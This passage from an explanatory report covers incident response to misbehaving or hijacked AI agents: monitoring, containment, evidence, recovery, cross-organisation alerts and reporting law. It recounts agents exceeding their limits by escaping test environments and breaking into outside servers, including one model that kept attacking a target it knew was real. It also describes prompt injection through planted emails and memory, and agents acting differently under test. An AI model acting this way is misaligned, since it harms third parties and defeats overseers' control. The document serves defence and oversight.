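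*During detection*, operators should monitor for unexpected activity (practice 3) and check and protect the monitors (practice 4). A broken monitor raises no alerts, so operators may think nothing is wrong. The agencies advise giving agents instructions that state the task's scope and limits, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, so that violations are easier to recognise. They also want operators to decide beforehand what counts as a control incident or near-miss. Such criteria might have prompted OpenAI's responders to stop the ExploitGym run on 27 June.

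During response, operators should collect, retain and analyse evidence (practice 5) and shut down the undesired activity (practice 6). The agencies recommend preparing a control policy that sets out how to respond to particular scenarios, along with software that can enforce it automatically. Operators also need a quick way to block or terminate agents, and should practise using it in drills.

*During recovery*, operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work (practice 7). Blocking the known flaws may not be enough, as OpenAI found in July. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. AI systems should carry out these attacks only where they couldn't harm critical systems if they went out of scope.

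The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure (machines that the operator discards after each run), which would make it harder for one agent to leave messages or altered files for the next. The remaining practices concern coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public (see "How do warnings reach other organisations?").

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance tells operators to set up a channel for outsiders' reports and to coordinate with affected parties, but it offers victims little advice. For example, it doesn't tell a hospital what to do when it finds an AI company's agent in its network. A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a security training organisation, raises this problem by asking whether an organisation's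 incident plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers.

The hospital could follow NIST's general guide for most of its response, and the October guidance isn't presented as a replacement for that guide. But the operator has evidence the hospital can't get from its own systems, such as the agent's instructions and a record of the files it copied. The hospital also needs to know whether the agent has stopped and whether other agents received its passwords. Because the practices are voluntary, they give the hospital no right to any of this information.

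### CISA's alert on attack frameworks

CISA issued an alert on 30 November 2026 that addressed possible victims more directly. It lists five frameworks that attackers have used in the United States: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses, so much of the advice is also familiar.

Organisations should put fewer systems on the open internet and install security updates promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws. They should consider removing any system they can't update soon. CISA also recommends login methods that resist phishing, accounts with as few permissions as possible, and networks divided into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest.

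These measures make attacks harder and containment less disruptive. For example, if a company's website and payroll system share a network and an account, isolating the website may delay everyone's pay. When the two are separate, the security team can disconnect the website without affecting payroll.

CISA urges organisations to write and rehearse response plans for four situations: an attack on a public-facing system, a compromised identity, misuse of permissions granted to software, and exposed secrets. It also wants them to choose who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, and to practise collecting evidence from their main systems, including disk images and captures of working memory.

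### The FBI's Countershift campaign

The FBI launched Countershift, a national campaign on defence against cyberattacks, on the same day as CISA's alert. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the campaign runs until 1 March, involves all 55 FBI field offices and aims to put victims in touch with the bureau sooner. *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) lists AI-driven attacks, stolen machine credentials, compromised software updates and keeping services running during an attack among the six problems the campaign addresses.

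*Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, the campaign's first guide, concentrates on speed. The FBI cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of intrusions that another firm investigated, data theft took 72 minutes. Ordinary procedures can be too slow to stop this. If a team needs 45 minutes to investigate an alert, as in Prophet Security's survey, an intruder moving at the average speed will have spread before the team finishes. The intrusion figures aren't specific to agents, so they don't show how much faster agents are.

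The guide asks an organisation to start with one service that people depend on, such as a website where customers pay bills, and take three steps:

1. *Decide who and what can act.* The organisation lists which protections work automatically, what the on-call responder may do without asking, and who decides if the usual person can't be reached. The person with authority over the service writes down when they would take it offline, for instance if an attacker controlled the systems that run it.
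2. *Check that protection reached every affected system.* After a warning, the organisation records which systems it has protected, which remain exposed and who is responsible for them. Someone then repeats an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to confirm that the service still works.
3. *Confirm that the intruder has lost access.* The organisation disables the stolen account, ends its open sessions and looks for other places where the intruder used it. It also checks the keys and tokens that software uses.

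The second step matters when suppliers run part of a service. An organisation may block an attack on its main website but forget an old supplier portal that leads to the same customer records. The FBI suggests asking suppliers beforehand what they will block on their own and what they will block only with permission.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told The IT Nerd that such campaigns usually achieve very little, though the FBI's involvement gave some hope that this one would reach more people. He called the recommendations solid but wanted funding for towns that can't afford to follow them. The lack of money is a serious limitation, because a list of who may act is useless if nobody is on duty to read the alert.

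### What evidence should investigators keep?

Containing an incident can destroy evidence. Restarting a machine erases its working memory, and deleting a compromised agent may delete its conversation history. Discarding the single-use machines that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend after a run also destroys any records stored only there, so operators who use them need to send logs elsewhere while the agent is still working.

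For an incident involving an agent, investigators need more than ordinary login and network records:

| What to preserve | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read, including instructions, emails, web pages and tool results | Whether somebody instructed the action |
| Tool calls, with their times and results | What the agent tried to do and what happened |
| The versions and settings of the model and scaffolding | Which system acted, and how to test it later |
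| The agent's memory and the history of changes to it | When a planted instruction entered, and which sessions it affected |
| Queued tasks and the delegation chain | What may still run, and which other agents to check |
| Login, network and EDR records | Whether the agent's own log is complete |
| Disk images and captures of working memory | Programs or keys that the logs missed |

Deciding how long to keep these records is difficult because nobody knows when an incident will be discovered. The FBI recommends keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days. If a victim of Anthropic's January 2026 incident had kept its logs for only 90 days, it might have had none from the break-in left to check by the time Anthropic discovered it.

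Investigators also need to show that nobody altered the records. The SANS questionnaire asks whether an organisation could prove that its files were not tampered with, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering. An organisation can detect later changes to a log file by hashing it as soon as it arrives and storing the hash where the intruder can't reach it. This won't reveal changes made before the file was hashed, so logs should leave the affected machine as quickly as possible.

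SANS also asks what an organisation would do if its model provider refused to process its files during an incident. An investigator who uses an AI model to read an attacker's code may trigger safeguards meant to stop attackers. A model run on the organisation's own machines could serve as a backup if the team has set it up beforehand.

#### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of its own actions is unreliable evidence. When an investigator asks the customer service agent why it emailed the customer list, the model writes a plausible answer based on the text available to it. It has no separate, reliable record of what caused its earlier choice. If the malicious email is still in that text, it may influence the answer too. For example, if the email said that the company's auditors had requested the list, the agent might repeat this as fact.

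Reasoning that the model wrote during the incident is more useful. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed that Claude had recognised a target as a real company and continued anyway, which a network log could not have shown. But written reasoning can be incomplete or wrong, and it doesn't prove that an action happened. Investigators would need the file server's log to confirm, for instance, that the agent deleted its copy of the list.

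#### Why rerunning the agent may not reproduce the incident

An investigator might rerun the agent on the same task to see whether it repeats the mistake. The second run may differ from the first because models usually choose their words partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different series of actions. The attacker may also have taken down the web page that carried the malicious instruction, or the provider may have updated the model.

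A few harmless reruns are weak evidence that an agent is safe to restart. If an agent misbehaves in one out of every 50 runs, ten reruns will all look harmless about 82% of the time, and the investigator would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Rerunning can also be dangerous if the agent still has access to real systems. Investigators should use an isolated copy with fake credentials, although the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

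Investigators can reconstruct the original events more reliably by going through the saved tool calls and results in order than by rerunning the model and letting it choose again. Reruns are better for estimating how likely the same events are to happen again.

Practice in this area is still unsettled. In November 2026, NIST listed evidence collection as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop, deploy and use models.

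### Recovering memory, tasks and credentials

Before restarting an agent, its owner has to remove whatever could make the incident continue. Reinstalling the software may not do this, because the agent will often reload the same memory, resume the same tasks and use the same keys.

Suppose the malicious email told the customer service agent to remember that an outside address belongs to the company's auditors. A week later, the agent could send that address another file, even though nobody can find the original email. The simplest remedy is to restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the email arrived, but this also removes everything the agent has legitimately learned since. If the system records where each memory came from, the owner can delete only the entries that came from the email or later sessions that relied on it. Without such records, the owner may have to choose between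 losing useful information and keeping a hidden instruction.

Queued tasks can restart an attack without any new instruction. The agent may have scheduled a weekly export of customer records or asked another agent to send the file overnight. The owner should stop the queue before turning the agent back on and then check who authorised each task. Deleting the whole queue would be quicker, but it would also delete genuine customers' refunds.

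*Copied credentials* are dangerous even if the agent never runs again, as the second wave of the s1ngularity attack showed. The owner should replace every secret the agent could read during the incident, since a missing log entry doesn't prove that nobody copied it. The owner should put new keys on a machine only after the intruder has lost control of it, because otherwise the intruder can steal those too.

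Stopping an agent is much easier if its owner already knows what it can reach. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advised companies to list the keys, accounts and delegation tokens their AI systems use. Saul also recommended documenting how each system fails and where a compromise could look like normal behaviour.

After these repairs, the owner can restart the agent with less authority than before. The customer service agent could begin by drafting replies for a person to send. If it handles copies of the earlier malicious emails safely and its logs look normal, the owner can restore its tools one at a time. After a hijacking, the owner should also test different emails that attempt the same attack, because an attacker can change the sender or wording to get past a block.

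Restarting an agent should require stronger evidence after a control incident than after a hijacking. Removing the attacker's text may solve much of the problem after a hijacking, but in a control incident the behaviour came from the agent itself. The operator can change the model or the instructions, but can't easily show that the agent will never do something similar. It is more practical to show that the agent can't cause serious harm if it does. If the operator can't show this, the agent should stay off or work only in a more restricted environment.

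### AIR, a system that makes agents repair their own mistakes

Researchers have tried to build parts of incident response into the agent itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's work after each tool call, using rules that a developer writes in ordinary language. Each rule names a tool, describes what would count as an incident and specifies how to repair it.

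Under one of their rules, after an agent runs Python code, the system asks it to check whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In the example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. This is broader than the original problem, so it could also prevent harmless copying.

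Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5. A coding agent received 750 risky programming tasks, such as deleting sensitive files or installing untrusted software. Another agent received 250 dangerous household tasks, such as putting a fork in a microwave, and a third received 210 web browsing tasks involving risks such as phishing. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed to carry them out. Adding up the results for each category gives these totals:

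| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Successfully repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (95.6%) | All 122 in categories where repair was possible | 535 (94.4%) |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (93.7%) | 138 (96.5%) |
| Web browsing | 47 | 44 (93.6%) | 43 (91.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

The coding agent's repair rate looks perfect because it excludes most incidents. The researchers considered repair inapplicable in categories covering 445 of the 567 incidents, such as publishing private files, because the damage was irreversible. AIR checks for an incident after the agent acts, so it can make a second irreversible mistake less likely but can't prevent the first.

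AIR took about 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident, another 11 to 26 seconds to repair it, and 36 to 94 seconds to write the new rule. Its checks also made harmless household tasks take 44% longer and harmless browsing tasks 40% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that running the checks in parallel on a smaller model could reduce this delay.

The researchers wrote the rules using the same risk categories they later tested. The results therefore show that AIR can recognise problems someone has already described, but provide little evidence that it can recognise unexpected ones. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 84.6% for coding and 88.6% for browsing. Some of its rules were too narrow, and others specified impossible repairs, such as restoring a file the agent had permanently deleted.

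AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless household and browsing tasks. That is encouraging, but with so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The agent also finished only eight of the 35 browsing tasks, and there was no comparable test for coding.

AIR has a more basic limit because it relies on the agent to judge and repair its own actions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR may become less reliable on complex tasks and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person. But a hijacked agent could be certain and wrong, because the text that misled it may also convince it that no incident has occurred. AIR looks most useful for ordinary mistakes that an agent can undo. Owners still need external controls that can stop the agent without its cooperation.

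### When should containment be automatic?

An automatic system can revoke a key within seconds, but it will sometimes revoke the wrong one. Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm each mistake would cause.

Suppose *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *D* is the damage that containment would prevent, and *C* is the cost of interrupting legitimate work. Containment is better on average if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*C* + *D*). If wrongly pausing an invoice agent costs $200 and a successful hijacking costs $50,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.4%. If wrongly stopping a water plant costs $500,000 and an attack would cost $1 million, stopping it is worthwhile only when the chance of a real attack is above one in three.

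These numbers are invented, but they show why one rule for all alerts would work badly. In the earlier illustration of AI triage, 8.6% of the remaining alerts were real. At that rate, it would make sense to pause the invoice agent automatically but not to stop the water plant automatically. The calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as a hospital losing access to patients' records.

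An attacker could also exploit automatic containment by deliberately triggering it. If three failed logins disable an account, anybody who knows the account's name can lock out its owner. The FBI therefore recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections and testing that the responsible person is notified and can undo them. Each automatic action should have a time for review. Some can expire, while others should stay in place until somebody confirms that the danger has passed.

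Stopping an agent can be dangerous in industrial systems. An agent that adjusts pumps or valves may be halfway through a sequence, and cutting it off could leave equipment in an unsafe position. The FBI notes that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some of these systems. The operator could allow connections only from approved networks and switch off nonessential functions while the plant keeps running. A restricted mode works best if the plant can run without the agent, so staff need to practise manual control before an incident.

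There is a good case for making these decisions in advance, when the people who understand the service have time to weigh the consequences. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what a company can isolate without breaking its main service, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Including the harm from inaction is important because it may be less visible, whereas a responder who shuts down a healthy service will probably have to explain why.

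Decisions made in advance can't cover every incident. An agent may use a route that nobody considered, or several alerts may arrive together and require conflicting actions. As well as instructions for familiar cases, the written plan should give the responder some general authority, such as permission to isolate any office computer for an hour. The person responsible for an essential service should still decide on any action that could interrupt it, as the FBI advises, and a deputy should be able to decide if that person is unavailable.

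For small organisations, the obstacle may be a lack of staff rather than a lack of authority. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos says that someone at a small water utility might get an alert at 2 a.m. and have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Thomas wants the federal government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share, and for regional responders who understand industrial equipment. With that help, a utility could leave fewer decisions to automatic systems, because somebody qualified would be available to make them.

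## How do warnings reach other organisations?

Containing an agent protects the organisation that caught it. Other organisations may be facing the same agent without knowing, and they can't search for it until somebody tells them what to look for.

### Three records of one campaign

Suppose an attacker has stolen cloud keys from twelve companies and tells an agent to find out what each key opens. One of the companies sells dental supplies. Within a quarter of an hour, three organisations record part of the attack on it:

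| Time | Who holds the record | What it shows | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Model provider | A customer's agent asks how to list everything a cloud key can reach | Administrators ask this every day |
| 02:13 | Cloud company | The dental supplier's key logs in from an unfamiliar server | Companies often move their software to new servers |
| 02:21 | Dental supplier | A low-severity alert says the backup account copied a large folder | Backup accounts exist to copy folders |

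Shared details are much stronger evidence of a connection between these records than their times are. If the cloud company sees 5,000 logins from unfamiliar servers a day, about ten will fall within any three minutes, so the times alone wouldn't connect the records. The agent's messages to the model provider and the cloud company's login record both contain the same key identifier. The login record also contains the server's address, and the supplier's alert shows the folder going to that address. Together, the records show that an agent used a stolen key to take the supplier's files.

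The provider can then search the same account for other keys and find eleven more. Their owners may still have time to replace them. The supplier could not have warned these companies, because it didn't know they were targets, and the provider had no reason to think the keys were stolen.

A real campaign could be harder to piece together. If the attacker used a different provider for each key, no provider would have the list of twelve, and an agent ID would help only if the agent presented one. But the organisations may need to share very little. In the example, they matched a key identifier and an address without exchanging the agent's conversation or the supplier's files.

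### Who hears what, and how soon?

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects threat reports from its members and shares them with the rest. The financial sector's ISAC has members in more than seventy countries, and the Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments in the United States. National agencies such as CISA publish alerts based on the incidents they see. Model providers publish reports on misuse, and anyone who discovers a break-in can contact the victim directly.

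| Channel | Who receives the warning | What they learn | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice | The affected organisation | What the sender knows about that break-in | In Anthropic's July 2026 cases, three days after reviewers had identified them, but up to three months after the break-ins |
| Sector ISAC | Its members | Signs of attacks on the sector | Near real time where sharing is automatic; otherwise after a member reports |
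| National agency | Usually anyone, sometimes selected organisations first | Attackers' methods, signatures and advice | After the agency has seen and analysed enough cases |
| Provider report | Anyone | How attackers misused the provider's models | Often weeks or months later |

ISACs are organised by industry and national agencies by country, but the twelve companies in the example could belong to twelve industries in several countries. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also find that joining a sharing scheme takes expertise and staff time that smaller organisations often lack. Members may then receive a lot of data with little analysis or context.

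After CISA's November 2026 alert on attack frameworks, Harry Thomas of Frenos told Zurier that the government's response was late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, Thomas wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act, and to learn "what to look for, what to do first and who to call". This is a good standard for any warning, but many arrive too late or leave out some of this information.

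### What do model providers' reports leave out?

A provider's report could help a defender search old logs, write new detection rules and judge whether the attacker is likely to come back. Mittelsteadt and colleagues compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published up to early 2026 and found gaps in all of these uses:

| What a defender needs | What it is for | What the reports gave |
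|---|---|---|
| Indicators, such as addresses and methods | Searching logs and writing rules | OpenAI listed methods systematically, while Google scattered them through a narrative; specific indicators were rare |
| Model version | Recognising the model elsewhere | Often only a product name, such as "Gemini" or "Claude Code" |
| The attacker's set-up | Understanding how the agents worked together and got past safeguards | Usually missing |
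| Evidence for attribution | Judging who else is at risk | Often an assertion without an explanation |
| Prompt publication | Searching before logs expire | OpenAI published every few months; Anthropic's GTG-1002 report came out about two months after detection |

A victim could lose evidence during the delay. By the time the report was published, an organisation that keeps logs for 90 days, as the FBI recommends, would have had only about a month of records from before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations in the ten days after detection, while it was investigating, so some victims heard much sooner than the public, while other possible targets had to wait for the report.

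Providers have since shown that they can be more specific. In its 2026 accounts of break-ins by its own models, Anthropic named several model versions, dated the events and described how it had searched its records. It also mapped a year of misuse to MITRE ATT&CK, so defenders could compare the attackers' methods with those they already watch for. But a developer describing its own test can see far more of what happened than one reporting an outsider's attack, and doesn't have to worry about tipping off the attacker. Providers can also reasonably withhold the exact wording that got past a model's safeguards, since other attackers could copy it.

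### A common format for alerts

To fill these gaps, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an agent security alert standard. It would define terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation", so that readers could tell what a figure like "80 to 90%" measures. Each alert would include the basics that NIST already recommends for threat bulletins, such as the affected systems, the severity and what to do. It would also describe the model, the scaffolding and the agents' behaviour. Both people and security software could read the alert, and the software could start searching a company's logs at once.

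An alert about the twelve stolen keys might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How a defender uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Attack began 3 March, 02:10; found 04:00; alert sent 09:00 | Decides how far back to search |
| Model and scaffolding | Exact model version and the name of the attack framework | Checks for known habits of that combination |
| Automation | A person supplied the keys; the agent chose every later step | Estimates how fast the attack can spread |
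| Behaviour | One server logs in with several companies' keys, lists all storage and copies the largest folder | Writes a rule that still works if the server changes |
| Indicators | The server's address | Searches logs immediately |
| Severity and advice | High; replace exposed keys and end open sessions | Knows what to do first |

The behaviour matters more than the address because it is harder for the attacker to change. Security teams rank signs of an attack by this difficulty in the Pyramid of Pain, with file hashes and internet addresses at the bottom and tactics, techniques and procedures at the top. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would give the bottom layers low priority because agents can change them easily. They cite a CrowdStrike finding that 79% of attacks detected in 2025 used no malware, which left few files to hash. That figure covers all attackers, not only agents.

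Some behaviour, such as moving stolen files out of the network, can't change without defeating the attack. The tools an agent uses may also stay fairly stable, because only a few may suit a particular job and an intruder can't always install others.

The most durable signs of an attack, patterns of behaviour, are also the hardest to use. A small firm can paste a malicious address into its firewall in a minute, but turning a description of behaviour into a reliable detection rule takes a skilled analyst and good logs. An alert standard would therefore help more organisations if it required a ready-to-use detection rule with each description. It could also require providers to summarise their evidence for naming an attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise Anthropic for omitting such a summary, yet their own list of what an alert should contain has no clear place for it.

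The proposal borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes later, usually after a fix or an agreed delay. The proposal sets no deadline in hours or days. Agents complicate the timing because they may read a public alert and change their methods. But attackers can replace one provider's model with another's, so keeping an alert private leaves the other providers exposed.

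Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry group to write the first version of the standard because that would be faster. They prefer the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains widely used technical standards for agents and has many members. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already works on security but is small and entirely American. They suggest that NIST or an international body could take over later, and acknowledge that companies might adopt the standard unevenly or ignore it.

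### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

A better alert still depends on someone noticing the attack, which in the dental supplier's case required comparing the three records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a new body to make such comparisons, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE). It would collect signals from AI developers, cloud companies and other suppliers of agent services, look for patterns across them, and warn affected organisations and existing ISACs. It could also coordinate action, such as several companies closing an attacker's accounts at the same time.

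An ISAC mainly helps its members defend themselves, while the ACE's members would be expected to protect everyone else too. A model provider may be the first to see an attack that uses its model, even if the attack poses no danger to the provider itself.

#### The precedent from fraud

The model for the ACE is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share signals of scams and fraud. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft take part. This is good evidence that large competitors will build a sharing body together and that each has information the others lack. These figures don't measure how many scams the exchange has stopped.

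Information about agent attacks would also be harder to share. A fraud signal is often just the address of a scam website, and sharing it doesn't embarrass any member. A signal about an agent may contain a customer's conversation, and it may reveal that a member's own model carried out the attack.

#### How signals would travel

Mittelsteadt and colleagues use CRISP, a programme run by the electricity sector's ISAC, as a model for sharing information quickly. Participating utilities install a device that automatically sends records of their network traffic to a central team in near real time. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. The ACE could place similar sensors where customers' requests enter a member's service, or connect honeypots run by many members. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend a small pilot to test both.

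They take CRISP's success as a sign that the privacy problems are solvable. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a utility in CRISP shares records of its own network, while a model provider would share records of its customers' work. A network of honeypots avoids most of this problem, since decoys have no legitimate users, but it detects only the agents that visit the decoys.

#### Membership, control and money

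The ACE would need broad membership to follow an attack across several suppliers, including smaller model providers whose systems attackers might combine with stronger ones. Cloud companies could notice open models running on rented hardware, but nobody in the exchange would directly observe a model running on an attacker's own machines. Broad membership also makes trust harder, since companies share more when they know who will receive the information. The proposed compromise is a small inner group of the most important companies. Large banks have such a group, which has worked with US Cyber Command to disrupt attacks on the financial sector.

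One central body would get the most complete picture but could conflict with national laws, and a break-in there would expose everyone's data. Separate national exchanges would be politically easier but might miss the same connections that sector ISACs miss. A network of regional exchanges with a shared analysis team would be a compromise between the two.

Funding also affects whom an exchange serves. The Global Signal Exchange charges most members, which keeps it running but could exclude those who most need warnings. Government funding could keep the ACE open to the public. Mittelsteadt and colleagues see the United States as the natural sponsor because so many AI and cloud companies are based there, but they suggest other countries in case US funding proves unreliable.

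### What governments have set up since

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It was still a proposal in May 2026, when Mittelsteadt and colleagues argued that an exchange focused on agents would suit its goal better than a traditional ISAC, which has to cover every kind of threat to one sector.

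In July 2026 the White House announced a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Its members are to share information about vulnerabilities, which should help organisations fix flaws before agents exploit them. The ACE would instead recognise agents already carrying out attacks. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for another body, an AI threat fusion centre.

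On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. CISA would normally receive such reports, but Geller (2026) reported in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that the agency had no visible part in the task force. If the task force creates a separate channel, someone will have to make sure that reports sent through it reach CISA and the ISACs.

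### Legal duties to report

Late in 2026, the main rules covered different companies and different kinds of harm:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In effect since January 2026 |
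| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Awaiting a final rule |

The EU's duty covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including cyberattacks. Meta declined to sign the code. The Act has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk AI systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems.

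SB 53 requires developers to report a narrower set of incidents. They must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under these rules, a developer might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company and copies its code.

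US operators of critical infrastructure will eventually face broader reporting duties under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A utility may still have to notify other regulators. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident can require several reports with different deadlines and definitions.

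CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, and hopes that better data will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. The form uses MITRE ATT&CK terms for attackers' actions, which makes reports easier to compare. However, Anthropic found that ATT&CK had no entries for much of what agents add to an attack. If the form has no separate question about what agents did, CISA may receive accurate reports of agent attacks without learning that agents were involved.

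All of these laws send information to an authority, but none of them by itself warns the next target. California keeps SB 53 reports out of its public records, and the state's emergency office is due to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Even CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline is slow, because fast intruders can steal data in 72 minutes. A report filed at that deadline would be too late for companies attacked on the same night, but it could still help later targets of a campaign that lasts weeks, as the one in Mexico did.

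### Legal protection for sharing

Companies also worry that sharing information voluntarily will get them sued. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("CISA 2015", distinct from the agency CISA) protects companies that share signs of cyber threats with each other or with the government. The law requires them to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, and includes an antitrust exemption.

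The law's future was uncertain at the end of 2026. A temporary measure kept its protections in force until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). About three dozen business groups had asked Congress to renew the law for ten years. They cited AI threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again, but only briefly. The law has lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Trump administration wants a longer renewal, but some Republicans, especially Senator Rand Paul, have opposed one.

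Repeated short extensions are a poor basis for the ACE, which would take years to build and would ask companies to share continuously. It is also unclear how far a law written in 2015 covers records of conversations with an AI model. A malicious command may count as a sign of a threat, but the customer's other messages may not. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want lawmakers to check whether sharing these records needs new protection. They see similar uncertainty in Europe's data protection law and the growing number of rules that keep data within national borders.

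A company may also fear that a regulator will use its report against it. Under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure. Australia addresses this fear more directly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that information that organisations voluntarily give it about an incident can't be used for regulatory purposes, though any legal duty to report still applies.

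### Voluntary notice after a control incident

A developer may have no legal duty to report an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a stranger's server without injuring anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) partly fills this gap with voluntary advice. After an incident, operators should coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). The guidance covers far more events than SB 53 because its definition of a control incident doesn't require injury or even an outside victim.

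*Coordinating with affected parties* is the most urgent of the three when an agent has reached someone else's systems. The victim may depend on the operator for evidence, but the operator has to reach the right person. Anthropic managed to contact only two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it found in July. A company can make this easier by listing a security contact on its website and deciding in advance how to verify a stranger who reports a break-in.

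Victims also need a way to contact operators, such as the channel for outside reports that the guidance recommends. Hugging Face could have used one to ask about the OpenAI server name it had found, and the two companies might have identified the agents' owner sooner.

*Notifying government* lets an agency look for the same fault elsewhere. For example, an agency that received the first report about a test that Irregular ran could have asked Irregular's other customers to check their own tests. *Sharing information publicly* reaches organisations that neither the operator nor the government knows about. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted the search in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models.

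The public cases may be a small part of the total. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. This is a guess, and Anthropic found only four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts. Consistent reporting would help establish how many escapes happened, but under voluntary guidance the most careful companies will probably report the most and may look the least safe.

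Organisations that run services for others also need to inform their customers. Customers who read only that a service is "experiencing issues" can't tell whether to replace their keys. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries published a guide to crisis communication, *Communicating Under Pressure*. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* says the guide treats communication as a core part of incident response, as important as technical repairs.

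### What stops warnings from working?

*Privacy* becomes a greater concern as organisations share more of what agents and their users write. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only what they need to match, such as the key identifier in the earlier example. Secure multi-party computation could even let two providers find out which identifiers they have in common without showing each other the rest. Such methods work best when the companies already know what to compare, and help less with finding a new pattern in thousands of conversations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want research into the minimum data that detection requires.

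Competition discourages sharing even when the law allows it. A provider that reports frequent misuse may lose customers to one that says nothing, and a detailed report can reveal how its systems work. Requiring every provider to report would reduce this disadvantage. An exchange could also publish combined figures without naming the model, although the name could help defenders.

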